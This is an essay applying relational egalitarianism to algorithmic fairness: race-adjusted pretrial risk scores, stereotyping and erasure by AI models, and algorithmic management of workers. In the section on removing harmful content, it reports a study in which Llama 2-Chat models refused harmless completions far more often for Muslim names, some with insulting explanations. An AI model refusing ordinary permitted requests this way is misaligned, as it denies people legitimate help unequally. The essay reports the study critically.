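Strong evidence shows that detention harms defendants. Much of it comes from studies that compare similar defendants who happened to get strict or lenient judges. The results therefore apply to defendants judges would disagree about, who are also the most likely to benefit from a slightly lower score.

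Zhang has less evidence that detaining a Black person does more harm than detaining a white one. Much of her research on neighbourhoods concerns imprisonment in general, and a week in jail may not affect a neighbourhood the way years in prison do. APPR cites a study of the 75 largest American counties, but it found only that rising pretrial detention was correlated with more poverty and less social mobility, especially among Black people. There is more direct evidence that Black men spend longer in jail before trial. APPR's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a study that found this in two metropolitan areas.

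### Lowering the scores

Zhang concludes that if courts use risk scores at all, they should lower them slightly for Black defendants. The size of the reduction would depend on local incarceration rates, and the same reasoning might apply to other groups in some cities. She calls the result an "affirmative" algorithm.

Suppose a court scores 1,000 Black defendants, 400 of whom police would rearrest if all were released. At first, the court detains the 300 with the highest scores. It then lowers everyone's score a little, which leaves 200 above the cut-off for detention.

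| | Original scores | Lowered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 200 |
| Detained, would have been rearrested | 190 | 135 |
| Detained, would not have been rearrested | 110 | 65 |
| Released and rearrested | 210 | 265 |
| Released and not rearrested | 490 | 535 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 53% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% |

The court needlessly holds 45 fewer people, and police rearrest 55 more. Accuracy falls by one percentage point. In general, if a court releases $n$ more people out of $N$, and a share $q$ of those $n$ would be rearrested, accuracy changes by

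$$\frac{n(1-2q)}{N}$$

Here the change in accuracy is $100\times(1-1.1)/1000$, or $-1\%$. Zhang says that her proposal lowers accuracy for Black defendants, but this is true only if more than half of the newly released people would be rearrested.

Many courts detain people at much lower risk. In the New Mexico study, about 60% of released defendants in the highest risk category stayed free of new arrests and charges. Judges may have detained the most dangerous people with the same score, so the figure could be lower if everyone were released. But if the figure also held for those detained, the most accurate policy would be to detain nobody. Few people would adopt that policy for the sake of accuracy, which shows that accuracy has little to do with the real choice. Maximizing accuracy means giving one needless detention the same weight as one rearrest, whether the rearrest is for shoplifting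 or murder.

Zhang makes the choice for a different reason. She thinks detention also harms the 55 people who would have been rearrested, so even a court that could see the future should release Black defendants who would commit only minor crimes. Her argument is therefore more about how readily courts use jail than about mistaken predictions.

Zhang assumes for simplicity that the score determines the decision, but judges often overrule it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Griffin and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which court commissioners saw the PSA in half the cases. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 45% without bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. High scores therefore made them stricter, and lower ones might have made them more lenient. Across all cases, however, the PSA made no significant difference to new crime, days in jail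 or racial fairness.

In New York City, lower scores would have even less effect. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which predicts whether people will return to court, recommended release without bail for 87% of Black people and 85% of white people. In violent felony cases, judges followed such a recommendation for 43% of white people and 26% of Black people, partly because they gave extra weight to criminal records and housing problems, which the tool had already counted. If judges knew that a formula had lowered Black defendants' scores, some might add the points back.

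### Who would bear the extra crime?

If the court releases 55 more people who go on to be rearrested, many of their victims may be Black people living nearby. Zhang has several replies. Societies already give up some safety for other values, for example by requiring search warrants and refusing to try people twice for the same crime. Most rearrests before trial are for non-violent offences, and in Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants were rearrested for violence. Detention also leads to later crime, so releasing more people would prevent some rearrests after trial, partly offsetting the extra ones before it.

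Research on detention largely supports the last reply. In New York, Philadelphia and Miami, according to APPR, detention reduced arrests before trial and increased them afterwards by a similar amount. In Houston, people detained for misdemeanours faced 31% more new felony charges after 18 months than similar people who were released. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (*Locked up and awaiting trial*, 2025) studied three jail systems and found that a week or more in detention made the odds of missing court or being arrested about 50% higher.

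Omaha Daily Record's *Bail Reforms Across US Have Shown Releasing People Pretrial Doesn't Harm Public* gives newer figures for Washington. Between 2019 and 2024, 90% of defendants awaiting trial there stayed free of arrest, and 98% of those accused of violence were not rearrested for a violent crime. Such figures on violence are less reassuring than they look because they cover only people whom judges had chosen to release. The next people released would probably be riskier, as in the example above.

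Zhang also says that false negatives don't undermine relational equality the way false positives do, unless there are enough of them to make a neighbourhood unsafe. But someone who is afraid to walk home because of an assault has also lost a basic capability, and Anderson guarantees capabilities to individuals, not to neighbourhoods on average. The proposal is easier to defend if it covers only people whose likely offences are minor.

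Even then, one of Zhang's arguments should be dropped. Following the philosopher Tommie Shelby, she suggests in a note that Black people may have no duty to obey laws against offences such as shoplifting, because the society that makes those laws treats them unjustly. It is hard to see how a court could justify this to a Black shopkeeper, who lives under the same injustice and has to pay for the stolen goods.

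### Treating races differently

A formula that adjusts scores by race might reinforce the stigma Zhang wants to reduce. Lowering Black defendants' scores could seem to hold them to a different standard of behaviour, a complaint Anderson made about Roemer's method for smokers. Employers and neighbours might also assume that a Black person on release was more dangerous than a white one, as employers guessed at criminal records under "Ban the Box".

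Zhang can reply that the adjustment isn't a judgment of anyone's character. It would be justified by the harm detention does, and defendants would still face trial under the same criminal law. Anderson's principle of racial equality rules out contempt but allows some uses of race, and she has defended affirmative action. This reply answers the charge of official insult only if Zhang drops Shelby's argument, which does set different standards of conduct. Even then, the public could still take the adjustment as a judgment of character.

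The formula is harder to justify to a white defendant with the same record. He stays in jail while a Black defendant goes home, and he may lose his job and his flat just as quickly. Telling him that his neighbourhood can cope better doesn't help him, and it may not be true. If the reason for leniency is a community's high incarceration rate, courts could lower scores by neighbourhood rather than by race. That would leave out a Black defendant from a prosperous suburb and include a white one from a poor town where the rate is high. Only Zhang's point about racial stigma requires an adjustment by race.

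American law is a more immediate obstacle. When Zhang wrote, she was unsure whether the law required pretrial scores to ignore race. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The test it applied covers any government body that classifies people by race. The body must have a compelling purpose and use race only as far as that purpose requires. The Court accepted remedies for specific, unlawful discrimination, but not for the effects of discrimination in society generally. Zhang's main reason for adjusting scores is the injustice of American society as a whole, so a court would very probably strike down a formula that subtracted a point for being Black. A county might do better if it could prove that its own police or judges had discriminated unlawfully and that the adjustment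 only corrected for this.

Designers can also take race into account without using it to score anyone. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) questions some scholars' assumption that considering race to prevent bias discriminates against white people. Suppose a county checks its tool and finds that old arrests for minor offences raise Black defendants' scores but predict little. It could drop those arrests from everyone's score. This is much easier to defend in court than a separate formula, but it only removes bias, whereas Zhang wants courts to overcorrect.

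Rules that ignore race may do little for Black defendants. Since 2017, Massachusetts has required judges to consider what people can afford when they set bail. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that the share of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40%, while the share of Black people fell by 3.1%. This is good evidence for Zhang's view that equal treatment can leave an unequal system in place, but weaker evidence for changing the scores, since the Massachusetts reform was about money and left the decisions to judges.

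### Detaining fewer people of every race

If detention damages the capabilities that everyone needs to live as an equal, one can ask why courts should use it so much for anyone. Zhang accepts that abolishing pretrial detention may be the fairest policy. She argues only about which score is fairest while courts still use scores.

Anderson's theory favours the broader reform. It guarantees basic capabilities to each person, so a white defendant whom a court jails needlessly has a complaint whatever happens to other white people. But it doesn't clearly support complete abolition, because victims and witnesses also have a claim to safety. If a defendant is very likely to attack a witness, a court could justify detention even to that defendant.

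Large reductions in pretrial detention are possible without abolition. From 2013 to 2017, Kentucky automatically released many people charged with minor, non-violent offences. APPR reports that the release rate rose from 77% to 90%, with no significant increase in rearrests, although missed court dates rose from 10.7% to 14%. In October 2026, a court upheld a similar policy in Harris County, Texas, which no longer requires cash bail for most misdemeanours. The policy goes back to a 2019 settlement, reached after the old system was found to deepen poverty and do little for public safety (Nguyen 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). Other reforms have achieved less. Whiting (2026) reports in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* that Connecticut detains people at the same rate as before it changed its law.

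A relational egalitarian should also care about how courts make these decisions, which Zhang hardly discusses. In the Utah courts that *Triage Score* (2026) describes, a judge first decided whether to release a defendant by reading paper files, without a live hearing. The defendant had no chance to correct a mistake in the police account or explain who would look after her children. A lower score would improve her chances of release, but the judge would still not have to justify the decision to her.

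The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies recommends a different procedure, according to APPR's summary. A court could detain someone until trial only after a hearing that considers less restrictive options. It would have to find clear and convincing evidence of a serious risk and give its reasons in writing within three working days. These rules would protect defendants of every race without raising the constitutional problems of a racial formula.

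Hearings alone don't guarantee careful decisions. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, prosecutors must ask a judge for permission to detain someone before trial. A review cited by APPR found that judges granted 60% of these requests. In 37% of the cases where judges granted the request, prosecutors later dropped the charges, after the accused had spent a median of 120 days in jail.

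## Can relational equality explain what is wrong with stereotyping and erasure by AI systems?

A court that jails someone before trial takes away her liberty and often her job. An AI system can treat a group badly without taking anything from any particular person. Turkish, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". When people translate "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" into Turkish and back into English, translation software often returns "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". No doctor loses her job because of this, but many people think something is wrong with it.

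Researchers class stereotyping and erasure as representational harm, in which a system reinforces a group's lower position by the way it portrays or classifies the group's members. They distinguish this from allocative harm, in which a system withholds opportunities or money. The philosopher Youjin Kong (2025) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness* that distributive equality explains why allocative harm is wrong, but that we need relational equality to explain why representational harm is wrong. She agrees with Barocas and colleagues that unfair systems matter because they help sustain discrimination, but disagrees with them that equality of opportunity is enough to oppose it.

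Some cases involve both harms. A group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its software flagged harmless videos as adult content when they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender". They said they lost advertising revenue, an allocative harm. Kong thinks the flags also marked gay and transgender people as abnormal, and repaying the revenue would not change that.

### Four representational harms

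Kong takes four kinds of representational harm from earlier research (stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying) and connects each with one of Anderson's hierarchies. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still uses the same list for language models.

The translation software is an example of stereotyping. Kong, following the philosopher Erin Beeghly, argues that a stereotype can do damage even when it is accurate, so the fact that most nurses are women does not excuse the software. The software gives the prestigious job to the man, which supports the expectation that such jobs belong to men and so reinforces a hierarchy of esteem, in which people honour some groups more than others.

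Demeaning portrayals present a group as deserving less respect. Kong's research team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories involving an unsolved murder, a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit, though Kong calls this work exploratory and gives no counts. She thinks such stories also reinforce a hierarchy of esteem.

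Erasure means leaving a group out. Face-recognition software has performed poorly on Black women, and Kong connects this with standing because the poor performance suggests that their interests count for less wherever institutions use the software. How much it harms them depends on what the software is used for. A woman whose bank can't recognize her may lose access to her account, but she might be glad if a police camera couldn't pick her out.

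To reify an identity is to treat a social category as a fixed fact of nature. Some airport body scanners require an officer to choose "female" or "male" before the software compares a traveller's body with what is typical for that category. A nonbinary traveller may set off the alarm whichever button the officer presses. Kong classes this harm as an inequality of standing too, because the designers considered only the needs of people who fit the two categories. She treats domination as part of the wider structure of inequality and doesn't pair it with any of the four harms. But the scanner seems a good example of domination, since the traveller has to submit to a search and can't challenge the categories that led to it.

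Kong uses Iris Marion Young's idea of cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's experience passes for everyone's, to explain what the four harms have in common. Other groups become invisible because nobody considers their point of view, but they also become conspicuous because whatever distinguishes them looks strange. A 2017 study found that image classifiers were much worse at classifying photographs of bridegrooms from countries such as India and Pakistan than those from North America and western Europe. The classifiers often labelled South Asian wedding clothes as chain mail.

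Kong holds that any one of the four is enough to show that representational harm exists. Others define the harm by its consequences. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) identifies it with the real-world effects of what a system does, while Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, focus on changes in how people think and feel. They imagine an applicant who gets a loan but thinks less of herself after learning that the software rated her a credit risk. They also warn that associating a group with something bad isn't always wrong. Software that rates less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly and help officials see who needs support.

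Kong claims that these outputs reinforce hierarchies, so she needs some evidence about their consequences, since a story can't reinforce a hierarchy if nobody reads it. Anderson's view that school segregation wrongly branded Black children as inferiors, even if it did them no psychological harm, suggests an argument that doesn't need such evidence. But a government branded those children, and a language model has no comparable authority. The company that sells the model is easier to blame. If it knows that the model keeps portraying Pakistanis as murderers and does nothing about it, it gives Pakistanis' interests too little weight.

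### Can anyone distribute respect?

A defender of distributive equality can reply that Kong understands distribution too narrowly. People talk about distributing opportunities, even though opportunities aren't material goods. Respect can also be treated as a good that some groups may get less of, and stereotypes as a burden that software may place more heavily on some groups, just as a risk score may produce more false alarms for them.

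Kong answers with Anderson's point that esteem and standing are "essentially 'shared'" by the people in those relations. An official can give money to each person separately, but a person can't have a higher rank unless someone else has a lower one. Young similarly thought it misleading to treat opportunities, rights and self-respect as things people have, because these concern what people can do under common rules.

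This shows that respect doesn't come in portions, but it doesn't rule out comparing how much of it each group receives. Votes aren't portions of anything either, yet Anderson demands that every citizen have the same number. Researchers can also count how often a model casts Pakistanis and Canadians as murderers. Kong's own example of demeaning depends on this comparison, because the models would have shown no obvious bias if the culprit had been Canadian in half the stories.

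Counting bad portrayals is not enough, because equal numbers of them can still leave two groups with unequal standing. Suppose a model writes stories that cast Pakistanis and Canadians as murderers equally often. In a country where many people already distrust Pakistanis, the stories with Pakistani murderers will strengthen that distrust, while those with Canadian murderers will have little effect on how anyone treats Canadians.

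A defender of distribution could respond by comparing the stigma each group suffers instead of the number of portrayals. This would deal with the two kinds of story, but it wouldn't guarantee relational equality. If every group despised every other group equally, they would suffer equal stigma, but they wouldn't relate as equals in Anderson's sense, because they wouldn't recognize one another or think they owed one another any justification. This seems a better argument for Kong's conclusion than the claim that respect is indivisible.

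Kong also asks why anyone should want equal respect. She answers that all people are moral equals, which she regards as a relational principle. This doesn't help her much, because luck egalitarians also start from the idea that everyone is owed equal respect and concern. If that idea makes a theory relational, theirs is relational too.

### One kind of equality or two

Zhang bases her account of fair risk scores on relational equality. Kong thinks fairness requires distributive equality as well, and draws on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. Fraser distinguishes redistribution, which corrects economic injustice, from recognition, which changes cultural patterns that mark some groups as less worthy. She observed that social movements often treated the two as rivals, and that each side expected its own remedy to solve the other's problem. In her view, nearly every kind of subordination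 involves both economic and cultural injustice. Racial minorities, for example, face higher unemployment and lower pay, and they also face cultural values that privilege whiteness. Fixing one of these problems wouldn't necessarily fix the other.

Kong accepts that a theory with two principles is less simple than a theory with one. A critic might say that relational equality already covers the allocative harms. If a website hides housing advertisements from racial minorities, for example, it denies them opportunities and also gives their interests less weight. Kong acknowledges that such harms overlap, but replies that a theory with a single principle tends to neglect whatever it treats as secondary, as Marxist theory did when it treated racism and sexism as by-products of class exploitation.

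This is a good reason to look for both kinds of harm, but a weaker reason to believe in two basic principles. Because she cares about standing, a relational egalitarian can check who sees the housing advertisements without thinking that every unequal distribution is wrong in itself.

Kong's focus on structural inequality also means that distributive equality adds little to relational equality in her account. If an insurer's model wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars will have more accidents, she regards this as mainly an economic problem, because society doesn't systematically disadvantage red-car owners. The allocative harms she does count involve systematically disadvantaged groups, so relational equality already gives her a reason to object to them. The example of the two women with unequal inheritances would better support a separate distributive principle, since neither woman is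 in the other's power.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose a city could get more money to poor families by using software that publicly labels their neighbourhoods as failing. The view that both kinds of equality are equally fundamental doesn't settle whether the city should use the software.

### Why balancing the output may not be enough

Developers have tried to reduce representational harm by changing how often different groups appear in a model's output. They may, for instance, adjust an image generator so that its pictures of engineers show men and women equally often. Kong objects that this treats a problem about relationships as one about distribution. She considers several methods and cites a study or a well-known failure against each.

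One remedy is to swap groups, such as replacing "he" with "she" or a Black criminal with a white one. Chien and Danks argue that putting a female criminal in a story neither removes the association between men and crime nor ensures a realistic portrayal of female criminals. Kong imagines an image generator that often shows poor South Asian women when asked for people shoplifting groceries. Replacing them with wealthy white men would misrepresent who steals food and why, and would do little to improve how the generator portrays South Asian women. These arguments, which are not experimental results, show that swapping can be a poor remedy, but it could still help in the murder stories, where the main problem is that the culprit is always the Pakistani character.

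Another method is to remove harmful content. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*. They started from stereotypes that Meta had used to test its Llama 2-Chat models, and wrote harmless sentences for the models to complete, such as "Mohammed got into the plane to". They varied only the names, which suggested different ethnic groups. They ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models, including an older one for comparison, and labelled all 21,504 answers by hand.

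The older model gave harmful answers 6% of the time. The Llama 2-Chat models almost never did, but they often refused to answer, and some of their explanations were insulting. When asked to finish a sentence about Mohammed signing up his children for an activity, the largest model said it couldn't suggest anything that might promote violence. When the name was John, it suggested an art class.

| | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
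|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Muslim names | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| Refusals, white American names | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| Harmful refusals, Muslim names | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful refusals, white American names | 0% | 0% | 6% |

An automatic test for toxic language flagged none of the answers, because the refusals were polite. This supports Kong's claim that removing hostile content can leave the underlying association in place. But Chehbouni and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing refusal rates between groups, which is what a distributive fairness metric does. Relational equality helps explain why the difference is insulting, but wasn't needed to detect it. The study covers only one family of models, from 2023.

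Developers can also add more positive portrayals. In *More of the Same* (2025), Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b for biographies and personas of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. On average, the models produced more women than men, even in many male-dominated jobs, though not in jobs such as plumbing and carpentry.

They then compared how the models described women and men. Let $S$ be the words that distinguish one gender's biographies when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Let $F$ and $M$ be the words that distinguish women's and men's biographies when it does. For each word in $S$, they found the word in $F$ with the closest meaning and averaged the distances to get $d(S\,\|\,F)$. They did the same for $M$ and subtracted:

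$$\Delta = d(S\,\|\,F)-d(S\,\|\,M)$$

A negative score means the descriptions are closer to those the models give when asked for a woman. The scores for women and men differed significantly in all three models, and on average the gendered patterns were stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. Words about care, empathy and appearance appeared more with women, while words about family appeared more with men.

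Words about excellence, academic achievement, resilience and inspiration also appeared more often with women. Mickel and colleagues argue that this praise reinforces the idea that success depends on individual effort, and so distracts from the obstacles women face. Kong repeats the argument and says that models "increasingly" describe women this way, but the increase Mickel and colleagues measured was in gendered wording overall, not in these words.

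The praise is weak evidence that the models rank women below men. If the models had used words about excellence only for men, critics would reasonably have objected to that too. The score also measures only how different the descriptions are, and descriptions can differ without ranking one group below another. The words about appearance are more worrying, because people have often used comments on women's looks to trivialize their achievements.

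Finally, developers may ask for more diversity without considering the context. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of a Black woman as pope, an Asian Nazi soldier and an Indigenous Founding Father. Kong regards these as inaccurate and disrespectful. Adding Asian faces to a picture of the Nazi army doesn't make it more respectful to Asian people.

Kong prefers changes that help users question a model's output, and she takes two from Chien and Danks. A model could show several answers, so that people don't mistake one for the neutral truth. It could also offer stories centred on the experience of groups that the usual stories leave out. Chien and Danks acknowledge that showing several answers wouldn't prevent every representational harm.

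### What newer audits found

The failures of image generators that Kong cites date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Much of the more recent evidence about text suggests that balanced numbers can coexist with old stereotypes.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to begin stories about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. By contrast, the much older GPT-2 XL made 82% of its characters men.

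But when Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female, the order still resembled people's stereotypes. For example, suppose people think of mechanics as 90% male, lawyers as 60% and nurses as 10%. A model might make them 40%, 15% and 1% male, which would put more women in every job but keep the same order.

They measured the resemblance with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of occupations and 0 when they agree on half of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.64 against people's ratings of how male each job seemed and 0.54 against the actual American workforce. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the workforce, though GPT-4o only slightly. This is good evidence that stereotypes about jobs survived a large increase in female characters, but it doesn't show that the models gave women less prestigious jobs.

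Race shows why counting people isn't enough to explain what is wrong with erasure. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared personas from four models with the American workforce in 41 occupations. On average, the models underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while overrepresenting Hispanic and Asian workers. Judged only by the size of the gaps, white workers would have the stronger complaint. A relational egalitarian would worry more about Black workers, because their underrepresentation fits a longer history of exclusion.

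Other studies have found little difference between men and women. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), the gender gap across occupations was only about 2%, though ethnic gaps exceeded 10%. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) measured what share of sentences in a language model's essays about men and women used "agentic" language, which presents a person as capable and active. With neutral prompts, the share was 61% for men and 59% for women; with prompts designed to be biased, it was 63% and 29%. On this measure, the model hardly ranked women below men by default, but a biased prompt was enough to make it do so.

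Newer models haven't consistently done better. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5, for "diverse" user profiles and collected 10,000 from each. They measured how strongly traits such as gender and ethnicity were associated with occupation, education and social class. Some associations weakened in one generation of models and returned in a later one. The study measured the strength of each association but not which group it favored, so the measure can't establish a hierarchy on its own.

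The broadest of these audits is by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*. They collected about 650,000 short stories in 10 languages from 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to supply the rest. They looked for cases where a specified trait $a$ made another trait $b$ at least twice as likely as usual:

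$$\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}\ge 2$$

They then asked 247 people in Britain whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters judged harmful, and more capable models did no better. All 23 models associated nonbinary characters with creative work, and 12 associated Jewish characters with finance, but only 3 associated women with administrative jobs. Leading models get nearly perfect scores on older multiple-choice tests of bias, so recognizing a stereotype in a test question is evidently easier than avoiding one in a story.

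Some of these associations suggest a ranking, as when the models tended, in English, to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Other associations, such as the link between nonbinary people and the arts, are stereotypes that do not clearly rank a group lower. The raters judged whether an association was harmful, not whether it presented a group as inferior, so the study is better evidence of stereotyping than of hierarchy.

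Le Jeune and colleagues also tested two simple changes to the prompt. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters produced about as many harmful associations as a neutral prompt, which supports Kong's doubts about diversity as a remedy. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number somewhat, so at least one technical fix helps.

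## Does management by algorithm make workers social inferiors?

At work, some people give orders and others obey, so the main issue is domination. Anderson treats this as separate from hierarchies of esteem, in which stories and pictures can lower a group's standing without anyone giving its members orders. In her 2017 book *Private Government*, she argues that most American workers spend their days under dictators. She was writing about employers in general, but many of them now use software to assign tasks, track workers, set pay and dismiss people. Several authors have asked whether this gives employers even more power.

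### Private government

Anderson says that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private to the people it governs if they have no say in how it operates and it treats its reasons as none of their business. So "private" here doesn't mean "outside the state". A members' club, for example, is private to outsiders but public to its members, who can inspect its accounts and vote on its rules.

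Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason except the few the law forbids, such as race or union activity. The employer's authority therefore extends into their free time. Only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors into workers' homes and paid its $5 a day only to those who kept the house clean and didn't drink.

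Economists say firms have bosses because renegotiating every task with independent contractors would cost too much, and somebody has to coordinate the work. Anderson accepts this explanation. It explains why a manager may tell a driver which route to take, but not why he may fire the driver for a Facebook post. She thinks the law gives him that power, and that efficiency doesn't require it.

Most employers use only a little of their authority. Anderson estimates that a quarter of workers already know they work under a dictatorship, and that another 55% would realize it after a single bad decision by their employer.

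### Can workers just leave?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2015) gave the main economic reply in *Tanner lecture comment*, one of four responses printed in the book. He doesn't worry much about a boss's power if workers can easily leave. Firms compete for staff, and a company with a good reputation can recruit better people. He cites a study finding that in most American regions Walmart lacks significant monopsony power, the power to hold down wages because workers have few alternatives. Even a firm with such power might use it to cut wages while giving workers more freedom, since people who like their conditions will accept less pay.

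Cowen also defends employers' broad powers to dismiss workers. Contracts can't list every kind of misbehaviour, and a worker fired for a racist post may have been making her colleagues miserable. He complains that Anderson never says how many arbitrary firings there are. But he grants that workers often lose too much by leaving a job, for instance when their health insurance or visa depends on it.

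Anderson replies that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also imagines a version of coverture with free divorce and negotiable marriage contracts. A few lucky women would escape their husbands' authority, but most would only exchange one husband's authority for another's. Similarly, a worker who quits usually has to find another boss with the same powers, and often loses her claim to unemployment insurance.

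Cowen's evidence suggests that most bosses treat most people decently, which Anderson doesn't deny. Competition protects the freedoms that many workers want, but it does little for a worker whose politics annoy her colleagues as well as her boss. By Cowen's account, a boss who fires her may be acting on her colleagues' behalf, and she may deserve to be fired, but nobody has to hear her side first.

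Still, being able to leave easily reduces domination, and the comparison with coverture understates how much. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) acknowledge in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* that philosophers who define freedom as the absence of domination disagree about whether easy exit is enough. Philip Pettit and Robert Taylor think that competitive markets or a basic income could give workers considerable control.

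Much then depends on how easily workers can leave. Chetan Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, replies that an employer can have monopsony power even when it has rivals, and that Anderson's critics tend to assume full employment, which is rare. The German workers who underestimated what other firms would pay give another reason to doubt that being free to leave protects workers, since a better job doesn't help someone who doesn't know about it.

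Anderson proposes to protect workers in four ways:

- easier exit, for example by restricting clauses that forbid people to work for a competitor
- the rule of law at work, with published rules and a fair procedure before punishment
- a bill of rights that covers matters such as privacy and off-duty speech
- a voice in how the firm is run

She thinks nothing can replace the last of these, because the others limit a dictator without making him answer to the people he governs. Her example is German codetermination, under which workers sit on company boards. Cowen cites a study estimating that codetermination lowers shareholder value by about 26%. He attributes the loss to lower productivity, but shareholders can also lose because workers keep more of what the firm earns, so the figure doesn't measure only lost productivity.

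### Working for an app

Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025), in *Selling the self*, report that many platform workers describe something very different from the life of a flourishing entrepreneur. Gig work looks like a way out of private government because Uber drivers and Deliveroo couriers are often officially independent contractors who log on when they like. Anderson recounts that early egalitarians such as Adam Smith and Thomas Paine hoped markets would free people by making nearly everyone self-employed, and platforms offer the same hope. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, wondered whether gig work calls for concepts beyond Anderson's.

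Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the platforms dominate these workers. They use a definition close to Pettit's, under which someone dominates a person if they can make her options worse in ways she can't control. They call domination "algorithmic" when software directly determines how this power operates. The owners and managers are still the ones who dominate, since they chose the software and can change it.

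Platforms record every part of a job but tell workers little. In a 2016 study that Muldoon and Raekstad cite, Uber drivers had to accept a ride before learning its destination. Platforms also adjust the price of jobs in real time, which influences when and where people work. Customers' ratings affect who gets rewards and who loses access to the app. Some workers have lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision.

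The definition is too broad. A supermarket that cuts what it pays for strawberries makes a farmer's options worse, and she can't control the price, but few people would say that the supermarket governs her. Anderson's definition is stricter because it requires orders and punishments. Whether a platform meets it depends on what happens when a driver turns down a low-paying trip. If nothing happens, the platform is less like a boss than like a customer who offers a low price. If refusals count against her and she can lose her account for them, the offer is in effect an order. Muldoon and Raekstad report that low acceptance rates can lead to a review or dismissal.

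Software adds to a boss's power because it can watch thousands of people at once and adjust what each of them earns. Fish and Stark similarly say that digital surveillance strengthens private government. Software also replaces the supervisor whom a courier might have persuaded to make an exception, though supervisors have favourites. A program that applied published rules to everyone, and let people appeal, would bring a workplace closer to the rule of law that Anderson wants. Automation therefore doesn't make workers inferiors by itself, but it does when the company keeps the rules secret or changes them at will, and workers can't hold it accountable.

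### What managers and drivers report

Gig workers are a small part of the workforce, but ordinary firms use similar software. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about this software for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The table shows the share of managers whose firms used each kind of tool.

| | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
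|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The definition behind these figures covers any program that draws up a rota or records working time, whether or not it uses AI, so they don't mean that software runs nine in ten American firms. In every country, firms were less likely to use software to punish poor work than to reward good work.

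Some of the answers concern power. Of the managers who used such tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when the software made a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow its reasoning. A manager who doesn't understand a decision can't justify it to the worker it affects. Other answers concern stress and safety, with 27% saying that workers' physical and mental health had too little protection. A firm could solve that problem by slowing the pace of work, without giving anyone more say.

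Managers also said the tools gave them more autonomy. The OECD didn't ask workers whether their own autonomy had changed. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but that could mean a negotiation or a single meeting. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a union survey of about 1,400 European workers, reports in its headline that one in three were "left in the dark".

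The evidence about pay is more direct. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with drivers and union organizers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Pay fell, Uber's share of the fares rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. The drivers may not be typical, and other things changed over the same period. Lower pay isn't domination in itself. Pay also became less predictable, which is better evidence about power, because drivers who don't know how the company sets the price will find it hard to plan their work or object to a decision.

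### The pay gap among Uber drivers

*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) used company data to study more than a million American Uber drivers. Women earned about 7% less per hour than men, although the software that assigned trips ignored gender. The researchers, some of whom worked or had worked for Uber, attributed the whole gap to experience, location and speed.

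Drivers earn more as they learn which trips to take and where to wait. Women learned as much from each trip as men did, but they drove fewer hours a week and were more likely to quit, so the average man had more experience. Women were also less likely to drive in some areas that paid well but were less safe, mostly because they lived elsewhere and drove near home. Men drove faster and completed more trips. Cook and colleagues concluded that a pay gap can persist without discrimination.

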